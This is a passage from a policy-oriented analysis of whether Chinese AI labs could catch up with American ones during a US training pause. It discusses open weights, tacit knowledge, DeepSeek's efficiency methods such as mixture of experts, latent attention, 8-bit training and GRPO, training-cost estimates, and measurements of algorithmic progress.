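All of these are successes. A lab that tried to copy o1 and failed had no reason to announce it, so the typical attempt probably takes longer than the publicized ones.

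### Open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run that may have cost many millions of dollars. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many developers who call their models open withhold the training data or the full code. Without those, nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch.

A follower can still improve it, though. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier model K2 on about 15 trillion more fragments of text and images. K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each fragment, so by the usual rule of thumb this took

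6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is most of Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1. Because Moonshot had published K2's weights, any company with enough chips and its own data and training software could have attempted the same thing.

An open model is also a better teacher for a student model than one behind a paid service. A paying customer usually sees only the text the model produces, while a developer with the weights can see the probability it gave to every possible next fragment of text. These probabilities give the student more information to learn from, and training on them is what researchers originally meant by distillation. The open model's owner also can't cut off the developer's access.

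Developers in both countries have found that open weights don't give a follower the means to build the next model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs built their first language models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A little over two years later, DeepSeek released R1, built on its own base model.

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, also built on a Chinese model. When it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, Moonshot confirmed that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, to which Cursor had added more pretraining and a great deal of reinforcement learning. By June, Cursor was training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute, supplied by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026). Kimi K2.5 let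 Cursor start sooner, but Cursor needed far more chips to train a model of its own.

### Can copying make up for a shortage of compute?

Epoch AI thought that copying probably couldn't let a lab compete with a rival that has ten times its compute, because the leader keeps advancing during the roughly three months a follower needs for a new training run. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

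Knowledge also flows towards the leader. The big American labs read the academic literature and can study Chinese open models as easily as anyone else. They can also hire the people who had the ideas. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions are also more useful to labs with more chips. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, saves a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

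Epoch AI cites an economic estimate of how much companies gain from each other's research. When other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but the effect is far too small to suggest that copying helps as much as having ten times the compute.

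All of this assumes that both countries keep developing AI, and most of it matters less if the United States pauses. A three-month training run would still take China three months, but it wouldn't fall further behind in that time. Experiments would still require chips, but a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can do in ten months what the rival did in one. American labs would gain little from Chinese ideas while they were forbidden to train models, unless they could keep doing research and use the ideas once training resumed. Epoch AI's argument is therefore good evidence that China won't overtake the United States by copying while both keep developing AI, but much weaker evidence about whether China could catch up during an American pause.

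### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The history of weapons gives a more general reason to doubt that followers catch up easily. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and copied in documents or files. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has never been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so people have to learn it from each other or by trial and error.

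*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, August 1995) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but copying the design took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and it too took longer than the Manhattan Project.

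The Soviet case is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the Soviets spent much of the four years producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war. They lacked industrial capacity more than know-how. A Chinese lab that understands an American method but lacks the chips to use it is in a similar position.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that imitators' advantage in weapons, an example of what Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness", has shrunk a great deal since about 1900. Back then, Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. Imitators gain an advantage only if they can easily acquire the skills and factories needed to use foreign designs, and if the designer's know-how spreads quickly. Growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000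 in the 2010s, and a tiny error in one can ruin the whole aircraft. During the Cold War, Soviet spies found out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

China's jet engines were the Gillis' clearest example of slow progress. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why.

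### How far the comparison fits AI

Chipmaking fits this account well. It depends on extremely precise machines and years of experience, and China has struggled to match TSMC despite heavy spending.

Unwritten know-how slows the copying of AI models less than it slows the copying of jet engines or bombs. Someone who steals the blueprint for a jet engine still has to build the engine, whereas a file of weights is the working product and includes whatever its makers knew but never wrote down. Researchers can also test most ideas on small models within days, so trial and error is faster and cheaper than with jet engines, where a failed test can destroy the engine. China already has the skilled workforce that an imitator needs. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models. Accordingly, replication took four to seven months for o1 and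 AlphaFold 2, compared with four years for the atomic bomb.

Some know-how stays inside AI companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from compute, from methods the whole field had adopted by then, and from an advantage particular to the developer. Shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective by the end of the period. But some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did.

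The developer's advantage converts into compute as follows. In their model, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. Being made by Alibaba's Qwen team raises them by 0.667, so Alibaba's advantage is worth

10^(0.667 / 0.789) ≈ 7 times the compute

The same conversion for other developers gives these figures:

| Developer | Country | Efficiency relative to small developers |
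|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | about 60 times |
| 01.AI | China | 23 times |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 times |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 times |
| DeepSeek | China | 2 times |

If American labs had important secrets that Chinese labs couldn't copy, the American companies should be grouped at the top, and they aren't. But this is weak evidence about the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their compute, so their figures rest on an outside website's guesses, and OpenAI's true advantage could easily be 2x or 50x. The study leaves out reasoning models, where much of the progress since 2024 has happened. It also counts help from a teacher model as part of a developer's advantage, so some of that advantage may come from distillation.

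Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. If that still holds, chips matter more there than papers or secrets, and a follower that had read everything would still be held back by its hardware.

AI researchers can also take knowledge they haven't written down to new jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. Confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from sharing particular secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, so for now the United States probably gains more from this movement than it loses. That could change during a halt if ambitious researchers left for a country where they could still train large models.

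A long halt might also erode the leader's skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in effect be "uninvented" if their designers retired without training successors, and Andrea Gilli said that experience in weapons production is lost quickly when it isn't used. American staff who had not managed a frontier training run for five years would probably be worse at it, while Chinese staff working up to a cap would have practiced constantly. The effect should be small over six months or a year, especially if American labs kept training smaller models.

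### Openness now runs mostly from China to the United States

The claim that openness favours China fits 2023 better than 2026. In 2023, Meta published model weights and Chinese labs built on them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that, by 4 December 2025, five Chinese labs had 22 models ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. A year later, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, still trailed the frontier by far more than Moonshot's latest did. A Chinese lab wanting a strong model to build on would therefore usually choose a Chinese one.

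American labs also seem to be publishing less about their methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that leading companies are releasing fewer papers on their improvements, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that new training methods increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. Neither gives a count, so the size of the decline is unclear. Meta has also wavered on releasing model weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

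Academic research has shifted towards Chinese models too. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for research that used a language model. Among the 2026 papers that used several families of models, 62 percent included Alibaba's Qwen, almost as many as included OpenAI's GPT. The share that included Meta's Llama fell from 59 percent in 2024 to 41 percent. Alibaba benefits from this without copying America, because when academics around the world test new training methods on Qwen, it learns for free which ones work on its own models.

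So Chinese labs would lose little if American open releases stopped. They would lose more if American companies cut off paid access, because the strongest American models are the paid ones. An American halt would also leave Chinese labs with much of the public knowledge they rely on, because they would go on publishing for one another. In the earlier example of a follower that normally gains 2 points a month, the homegrown part of those 2 points includes whatever Moonshot learns from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese progress therefore depends less on American progress than a comparison of any single Chinese lab with Anthropic would suggest.

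American companies can also read and download this work. If the United States halted alone and Chinese labs passed it, American businesses could run the better Chinese models on their more plentiful chips for as long as Chinese labs kept publishing them. Washington may not want them to do so. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cursor told two House committees it planned to look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

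Chinese labs might not keep publishing, either. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Moonshot released K3's weights in July under a stricter licence than K2's. Under the new licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in revenue over a year must first sign a separate agreement. Open weights help a lab win users and attention when its rivals have better models, but a Chinese lab that took the lead would have more to lose by giving its best model away.

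## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains show

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has described its training methods in more detail than most of its rivals, so it is a good test of how far better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model, and reported that the final training run had cost $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

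Four techniques account for much of the saving. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic make pretraining cheaper, multi-head latent attention makes the finished model cheaper to run, and GRPO makes reinforcement learning cheaper.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which uses information from earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which processes one fragment of text at a time and holds most of the parameters. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every fragment. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts. For each fragment, a scoring function called the router selects the few experts that suit it best, and only those run.

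In most of V3's layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each fragment, and one more expert processes every fragment. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one fragment. Training therefore takes about an eighteenth of the operations that a dense model of the same size would need. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, since a dense model that large would probably be more capable than V3.

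Google researchers had built language models this way years earlier and had run into the main difficulty, which is that the router tends to favour a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their output counts. DeepSeek had also changed Google's design by using many small experts instead of a few large ones and by sending every fragment to the shared expert.

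### Multi-head latent attention

A language model refers to the earlier text each time it generates a new word. To avoid reprocessing that text every time, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier fragment, called a key and a value. The key helps the model find relevant fragments, and the value holds the information it takes from them. This stored data, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory.

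V3's attention runs 128 searches in parallel, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. In the standard design, every layer would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per fragment

V3 instead stores 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a compressed summary from which the model can compute all the keys and values, and the other 64 encode position.

Many rival models already had a smaller cache than the standard design. In grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023, several searches share a key and a value. With eight shared sets of the same length, a layer would store 2,048 numbers per fragment, about 3.6 times as many as V3 stores. Compressing a large table of numbers into a smaller one is also standard mathematics. DeepSeek contributed a way to do this inside attention while keeping the model about as good, and first used it in its V2 model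 in May 2024.

A smaller cache helps little in pretraining. It helps mainly when the model writes text for customers or the huge number of practice answers that reinforcement learning requires.

### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, can in theory multiply such numbers twice as fast. But eight bits allow only 256 values, so rounding errors are much larger and can ruin a training run.

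The standard method stretches the 8-bit scale to fit the largest number in a whole table, which leaves little precision for the rest if that number is unusually large. DeepSeek gives each small group of numbers in the table, such as 128 at a time, its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. DeepSeek's engineers also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely. In one test, a sum of 4,096 products was off by nearly 2 percent. Their software therefore moves the running total into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

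DeepSeek tried this on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion text fragments. The training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from training with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia had built the 8-bit hardware, and other researchers had already experimented with low-precision training. DeepSeek added the finer scaling and says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

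Another efficiency gain was a response to American export controls. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips than its H100. V3's experts are spread across different chips, and moving data between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once, so the chips are rarely idle.

### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the training software needs an estimate of the grade each attempt will get, because the model learns less from a correct answer to an easy question than from a correct answer to a hard one. PPO, a method OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the grade. The value model is often as large as the model it assists. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the value model is hard to train for language models, which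 typically receive a grade only at the end of an answer.

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to do without the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software compares each grade with the group's average:

advantage = (grade − average grade) / standard deviation of the grades

Suppose the model writes four answers, one right and three wrong, and the right one scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the scores don't change the model.

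The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as closely related to PPO. Comparing a grade with an average is also an old idea in reinforcement learning. Dropping the value model means a lab keeps two sets of parameters in memory instead of three, but GRPO usually needs many more answers per question (DeepSeek used 64), which offsets part of the saving.

DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a mathematics model with only 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions. The model's scores rose, and its most common answer to a question was right more often. But it did not become more likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. In that experiment, GRPO made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without obviously enabling it to solve new ones. DeepSeek made R1 by applying GRPO to a much stronger model.

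### What the $5.6 million covers

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in less than two months and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
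| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip hours DeepSeek reported fit the number of operations in the training run. Each chip would have done about 340 trillion useful operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does a similar check with standard formulas and gets about 2.5 million chip hours. There is no good reason to think DeepSeek invented the figure.

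But it covers only the final run. DeepSeek excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much that part helps.) It also leaves out salaries and data, and it counts two months' rent on 2,048 chips, which is far less than the cost of buying them. The figure of 5,000 hours for later training looks especially low because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model of the R1 type, and those hours almost certainly don't include training that model.

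Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's final run used about 0.6 percent of the chip hours DeepSeek had in a year. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of inventing a model like V3, but a better one to what a skilled follower would pay to train such a model from DeepSeek's published recipe. The follower would still have to collect the data and write much of the software.

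Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 in chip time, according to figures DeepSeek published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. This figure also leaves out earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵, for OpenAI's o1. The o1 estimate is speculative. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training, so the comparison is mostly between V3 and GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier. Epoch AI thinks people have often exaggerated how cheap R1 was.

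### Ingenuity or the normal fall in costs?

Many people concluded from V3 and R1 that a follower with few chips can match the leader through ingenuity. A shortage might plausibly even help. Epoch AI points out that a lab short of compute has to look for savings, and that it can try a risky new design because a failed run wastes less compute. A lab whose runs are many times larger has more reason to stick to a recipe that works.

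Amodei argued in his essay that V3 cost about what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after American labs had developed the models it resembled, so it should have cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than those models and allowed another factor of two for this, so by his arithmetic one eighth of their cost would have been normal.

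Amodei said that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the table shows as $20 million to $50 million. For GPT-4o, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate for o1. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense network with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

| Older model | Release | Training cost or compute relative to V3 |
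|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 12 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 to 9 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | about 12 times |

The comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude are within about a factor of two of Amodei's eightfold prediction, which is consistent with his account given how rough the inputs are. But this is not an independent check, because only Anthropic knows exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, the allowance for V3's weaker performance is a guess, and Amodei used the essay to argue for tighter export controls.

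*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 does not evade earlier scaling laws, which seems to support him. But its formulas predict only what a model of a given size should cost to train, not its capability. They support DeepSeek's accounts but don't show whether V3 was unusually good for the money.

Llama 3.1 fits Amodei's account less well. DeepSeek reported that V3's base model, released only five months later, beat Llama 3.1 overall with a twelfth of the compute. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of only 1.8 in five months. Meta had many more chips than DeepSeek but used them much less efficiently, partly because it had chosen a dense model. So ingenuity let DeepSeek overtake a richer company, though not the leader. Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek was roughly keeping up with the general fall in costs. That was still an achievement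 for a company with fewer chips, but DeepSeek came out well below OpenAI in Mertens and colleagues' efficiency comparison.

The gap between DeepSeek and the American labs on the Epoch Capabilities Index widened during 2025, after R1's release, which suggests that ingenuity can't fully replace chips. R1 reproduced OpenAI's discovery of reasoning models, and Epoch AI notes that most of the biggest advances have come from companies with plenty of compute.

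### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's 2026 models allow a longer comparison. V4-Pro came out as a preview in April and V4.1-Flash in September. The operation counts in the table use the same rule of thumb as before and leave out reinforcement learning.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters at work on each fragment | Fragments in pretraining | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
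| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus a lookup table | 8 billion to read, 16 billion to write | 45 trillion | at most 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to pretrain as V3. Over 16 months, that is about 2.3-fold growth a year, close to the growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity. DeepSeek was evidently still adding chips as well as using them more efficiently.

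*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) focuses on long texts, which AI agents produce when they work on a task for hours. V4 merges the cached keys and values of neighbouring fragments and, in some layers, uses only the merged entries that seem most relevant. With a million fragments of text in memory, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per new fragment as the previous model, V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the cache is roughly 2 percent of the size that a common version of grouped-query attention would need.

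According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per fragment in a chip's fast memory, a quarter as much as the earlier V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. A conversation of a million fragments takes up 0.9 gigabytes. At the first model's rate, it would have taken almost 390 gigabytes, the fast memory of about five H800s.

Much of this saving comes from letting layers share their stored keys and values, an idea that researchers at MIT published in 2024. The upper half of the network also works from the output of the lower half when reading a prompt, which nearly halves the computation needed for that step. DeepSeek credits YOCO, a design from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, as the inspiration. DeepSeek's additions include a way to decide which layers compute new keys and values and which reuse old ones, and 4-bit storage for most of the cache.

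When a model costs less to run, its owner can let it work longer or run several copies, which can make it more capable in practice. In preliminary tests on a programming benchmark with an eight-hour limit, a team of V4.1-Flash agents almost fully solved the task in 30 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. A pause that covered only training would not prevent this kind of improvement.

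DeepSeek's researchers report that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and programming, and 5 to 10 percent better on tests they had held back. It reached that level five months later, with less than half the pretraining operations. They credit both the model's design and better training data. But training data can include other models' output, and American allegations of distillation make it hard to know how much of the gain was DeepSeek's own.

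DeepSeek says the later training of V4.1-Flash contains "no algorithmic innovation". It used the same methods as for V4, with more data, more tasks and more practice attempts. The company was confident enough in the result to start retiring V4-Pro and moving that model's users to the smaller V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

In April, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, a shorter lag than CAISI's estimate of eight months. V4.1-Flash comes close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on many tests, but the researchers warn that a gap remains on the hardest tasks and that a narrow difference in scores does not mean their model matches the leaders. They expect further progress to depend on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together, so they expect to need more compute despite their efficiency gains.

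### Savings at Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu

DeepSeek and other Chinese labs also use each other's efficiency gains. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text, which the researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Moonshot adapted it to large models and estimated in *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that training with it took about half as many operations as training with the standard optimizer. DeepSeek then trained most of V4 with it. Moonshot, in turn, built Kimi K2 around DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and Zhipu used DeepSeek's method of reading only the most relevant parts of a text in GLM-5.

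Moonshot and Alibaba also save memory by quantization, which means rounding a model's numbers so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and would take up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. For K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, Moonshot stored the experts' parameters in 4 bits each, which shrank the model to about 600 gigabytes and roughly doubled the speed at which it generates text. To limit the loss of quality, Moonshot simulated the rounding during the last part of training so that the model learned to work with rounded numbers. Google researchers had published this method, called quantization-aware training, years earlier. Alibaba offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions of many Qwen models, which lets customers run them on fewer or cheaper chips.

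DeepSeek also trained V4's experts to work in 4 bits. On current chips this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek calculates that future chips could do these operations about a third more efficiently.

### Huawei's chips

Efficient models are easier to run on weaker chips, which matters to DeepSeek because it "cannot buy the compute it needs", as Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They add that Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to show what they can do. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

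TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported in December that DeepSeek had published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) reported that the software was already handling large-scale traffic. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the later stages of training for V4 models on a large Huawei system. Pretraining a frontier model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. But serving customers on Huawei chips frees some Nvidia chips for training, so even chips that are good only for running models would help DeepSeek during a halt.

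### What DeepSeek's methods mean for a halt

DeepSeek found these methods without frontier-scale runs. It developed GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. It tested 8-bit training on two models, the larger of which was about the size of V2, which uses 21 billion parameters for each token. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or 4 percent of V3's pretraining compute. If a halt stopped only the largest runs, labs in both countries could continue experiments of this size.

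Small experiments don't catch every problem. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers invented to carry more information between layers, often made training unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek had to add a mathematical constraint before it could use them in V4. During a halt, labs might collect promising ideas without knowing which would work in a frontier model.

American developers can use whatever DeepSeek publishes. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The American non-profit Ai2 trained the reasoning versions of its Olmo 3 models with a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, and *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes a way to add multi-head latent attention to any Transformer-based language model. American chip companies also adapt to Chinese designs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Nvidia's and AMD's software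 both ran V4 badly at first. AMD's engineers made theirs much faster within a month, and Nvidia accepted a fix that SemiAnalysis had written.

While both countries are training models, a published method that doubles everyone's efficiency doesn't change the ratio between them. If only the United States stopped training, only Chinese labs could use the method to train stronger models, though American labs could still use it to run their existing models more cheaply.

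A mutual halt would need to define its limit carefully, because a cap on training operations could let models in both countries keep improving. Suppose the two countries had capped pretraining at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in April 2026, just enough for V4-Pro. By September, DeepSeek could match V4-Pro's base model with less than half of that, and could have used the rest to train a better model. American labs could have done the same with DeepSeek's published methods.

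## Whether efficiency keeps improving when large training runs stop

DeepSeek needed only five months to match V4-Pro's base model with less than half the pretraining operations. At that pace, the compute needed for a given result would fall about sevenfold a year, and Chinese labs could keep improving during a halt without training a bigger model. But DeepSeek made these gains while the whole industry was scaling up, and some improvements in method help only in large runs.

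### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same result, such as a particular test score. If a score took 10²⁴ operations one year and 2 × 10²³ the next, methods became five times as efficient.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this figure could greatly understate progress, because it leaves out new abilities that older methods could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023,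 or about 2.8-fold a year.

The most recent of these estimates is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability score with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

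e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, which includes all the efficiency gains assumed in the earlier catch-up table, from 1.2-fold to fourfold a year.

The same equation implies that capability would rise by roughly 0.3 units a year if training runs stopped growing, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart, so an improvement of that size would take about three and a half years instead of two. This estimate assumes that methods would improve as quickly without larger runs and would help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

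### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest evidence yet that progress does not need ever larger runs on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models and discusses how labs could use such figures to pace themselves. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心 (Machine Heart), 2026), Kaplan wrote that the recent growth in capability has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

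*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. So a halt on only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped most of the year's Claude models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold to define frontier models.

Such a limit would constrain DeepSeek even less. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain V4-Pro, so even allowing for reinforcement learning, it could probably use several times as much compute before reaching the limit. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a tenfold increase in compute improves models about as much as 15 months of progress in methods.

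But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He considered a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient. Under those assumptions, a limit of 10²⁶ would have blocked Fable 5 when Anthropic first trained it, but the company could now build an equally good model just within the limit.

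Other American labs may also need more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures (IT之家 [IT Home], *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Anthropic's figures also show how much a model can improve without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss as each other, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of these gains, so labs could keep improving their models if a pause stopped only pretraining.

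Pretraining is also still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss over time reflects both better methods and larger runs, so the trend doesn't show how much of this progress would have happened under a limit on compute.

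### Methods that pay off only in large runs

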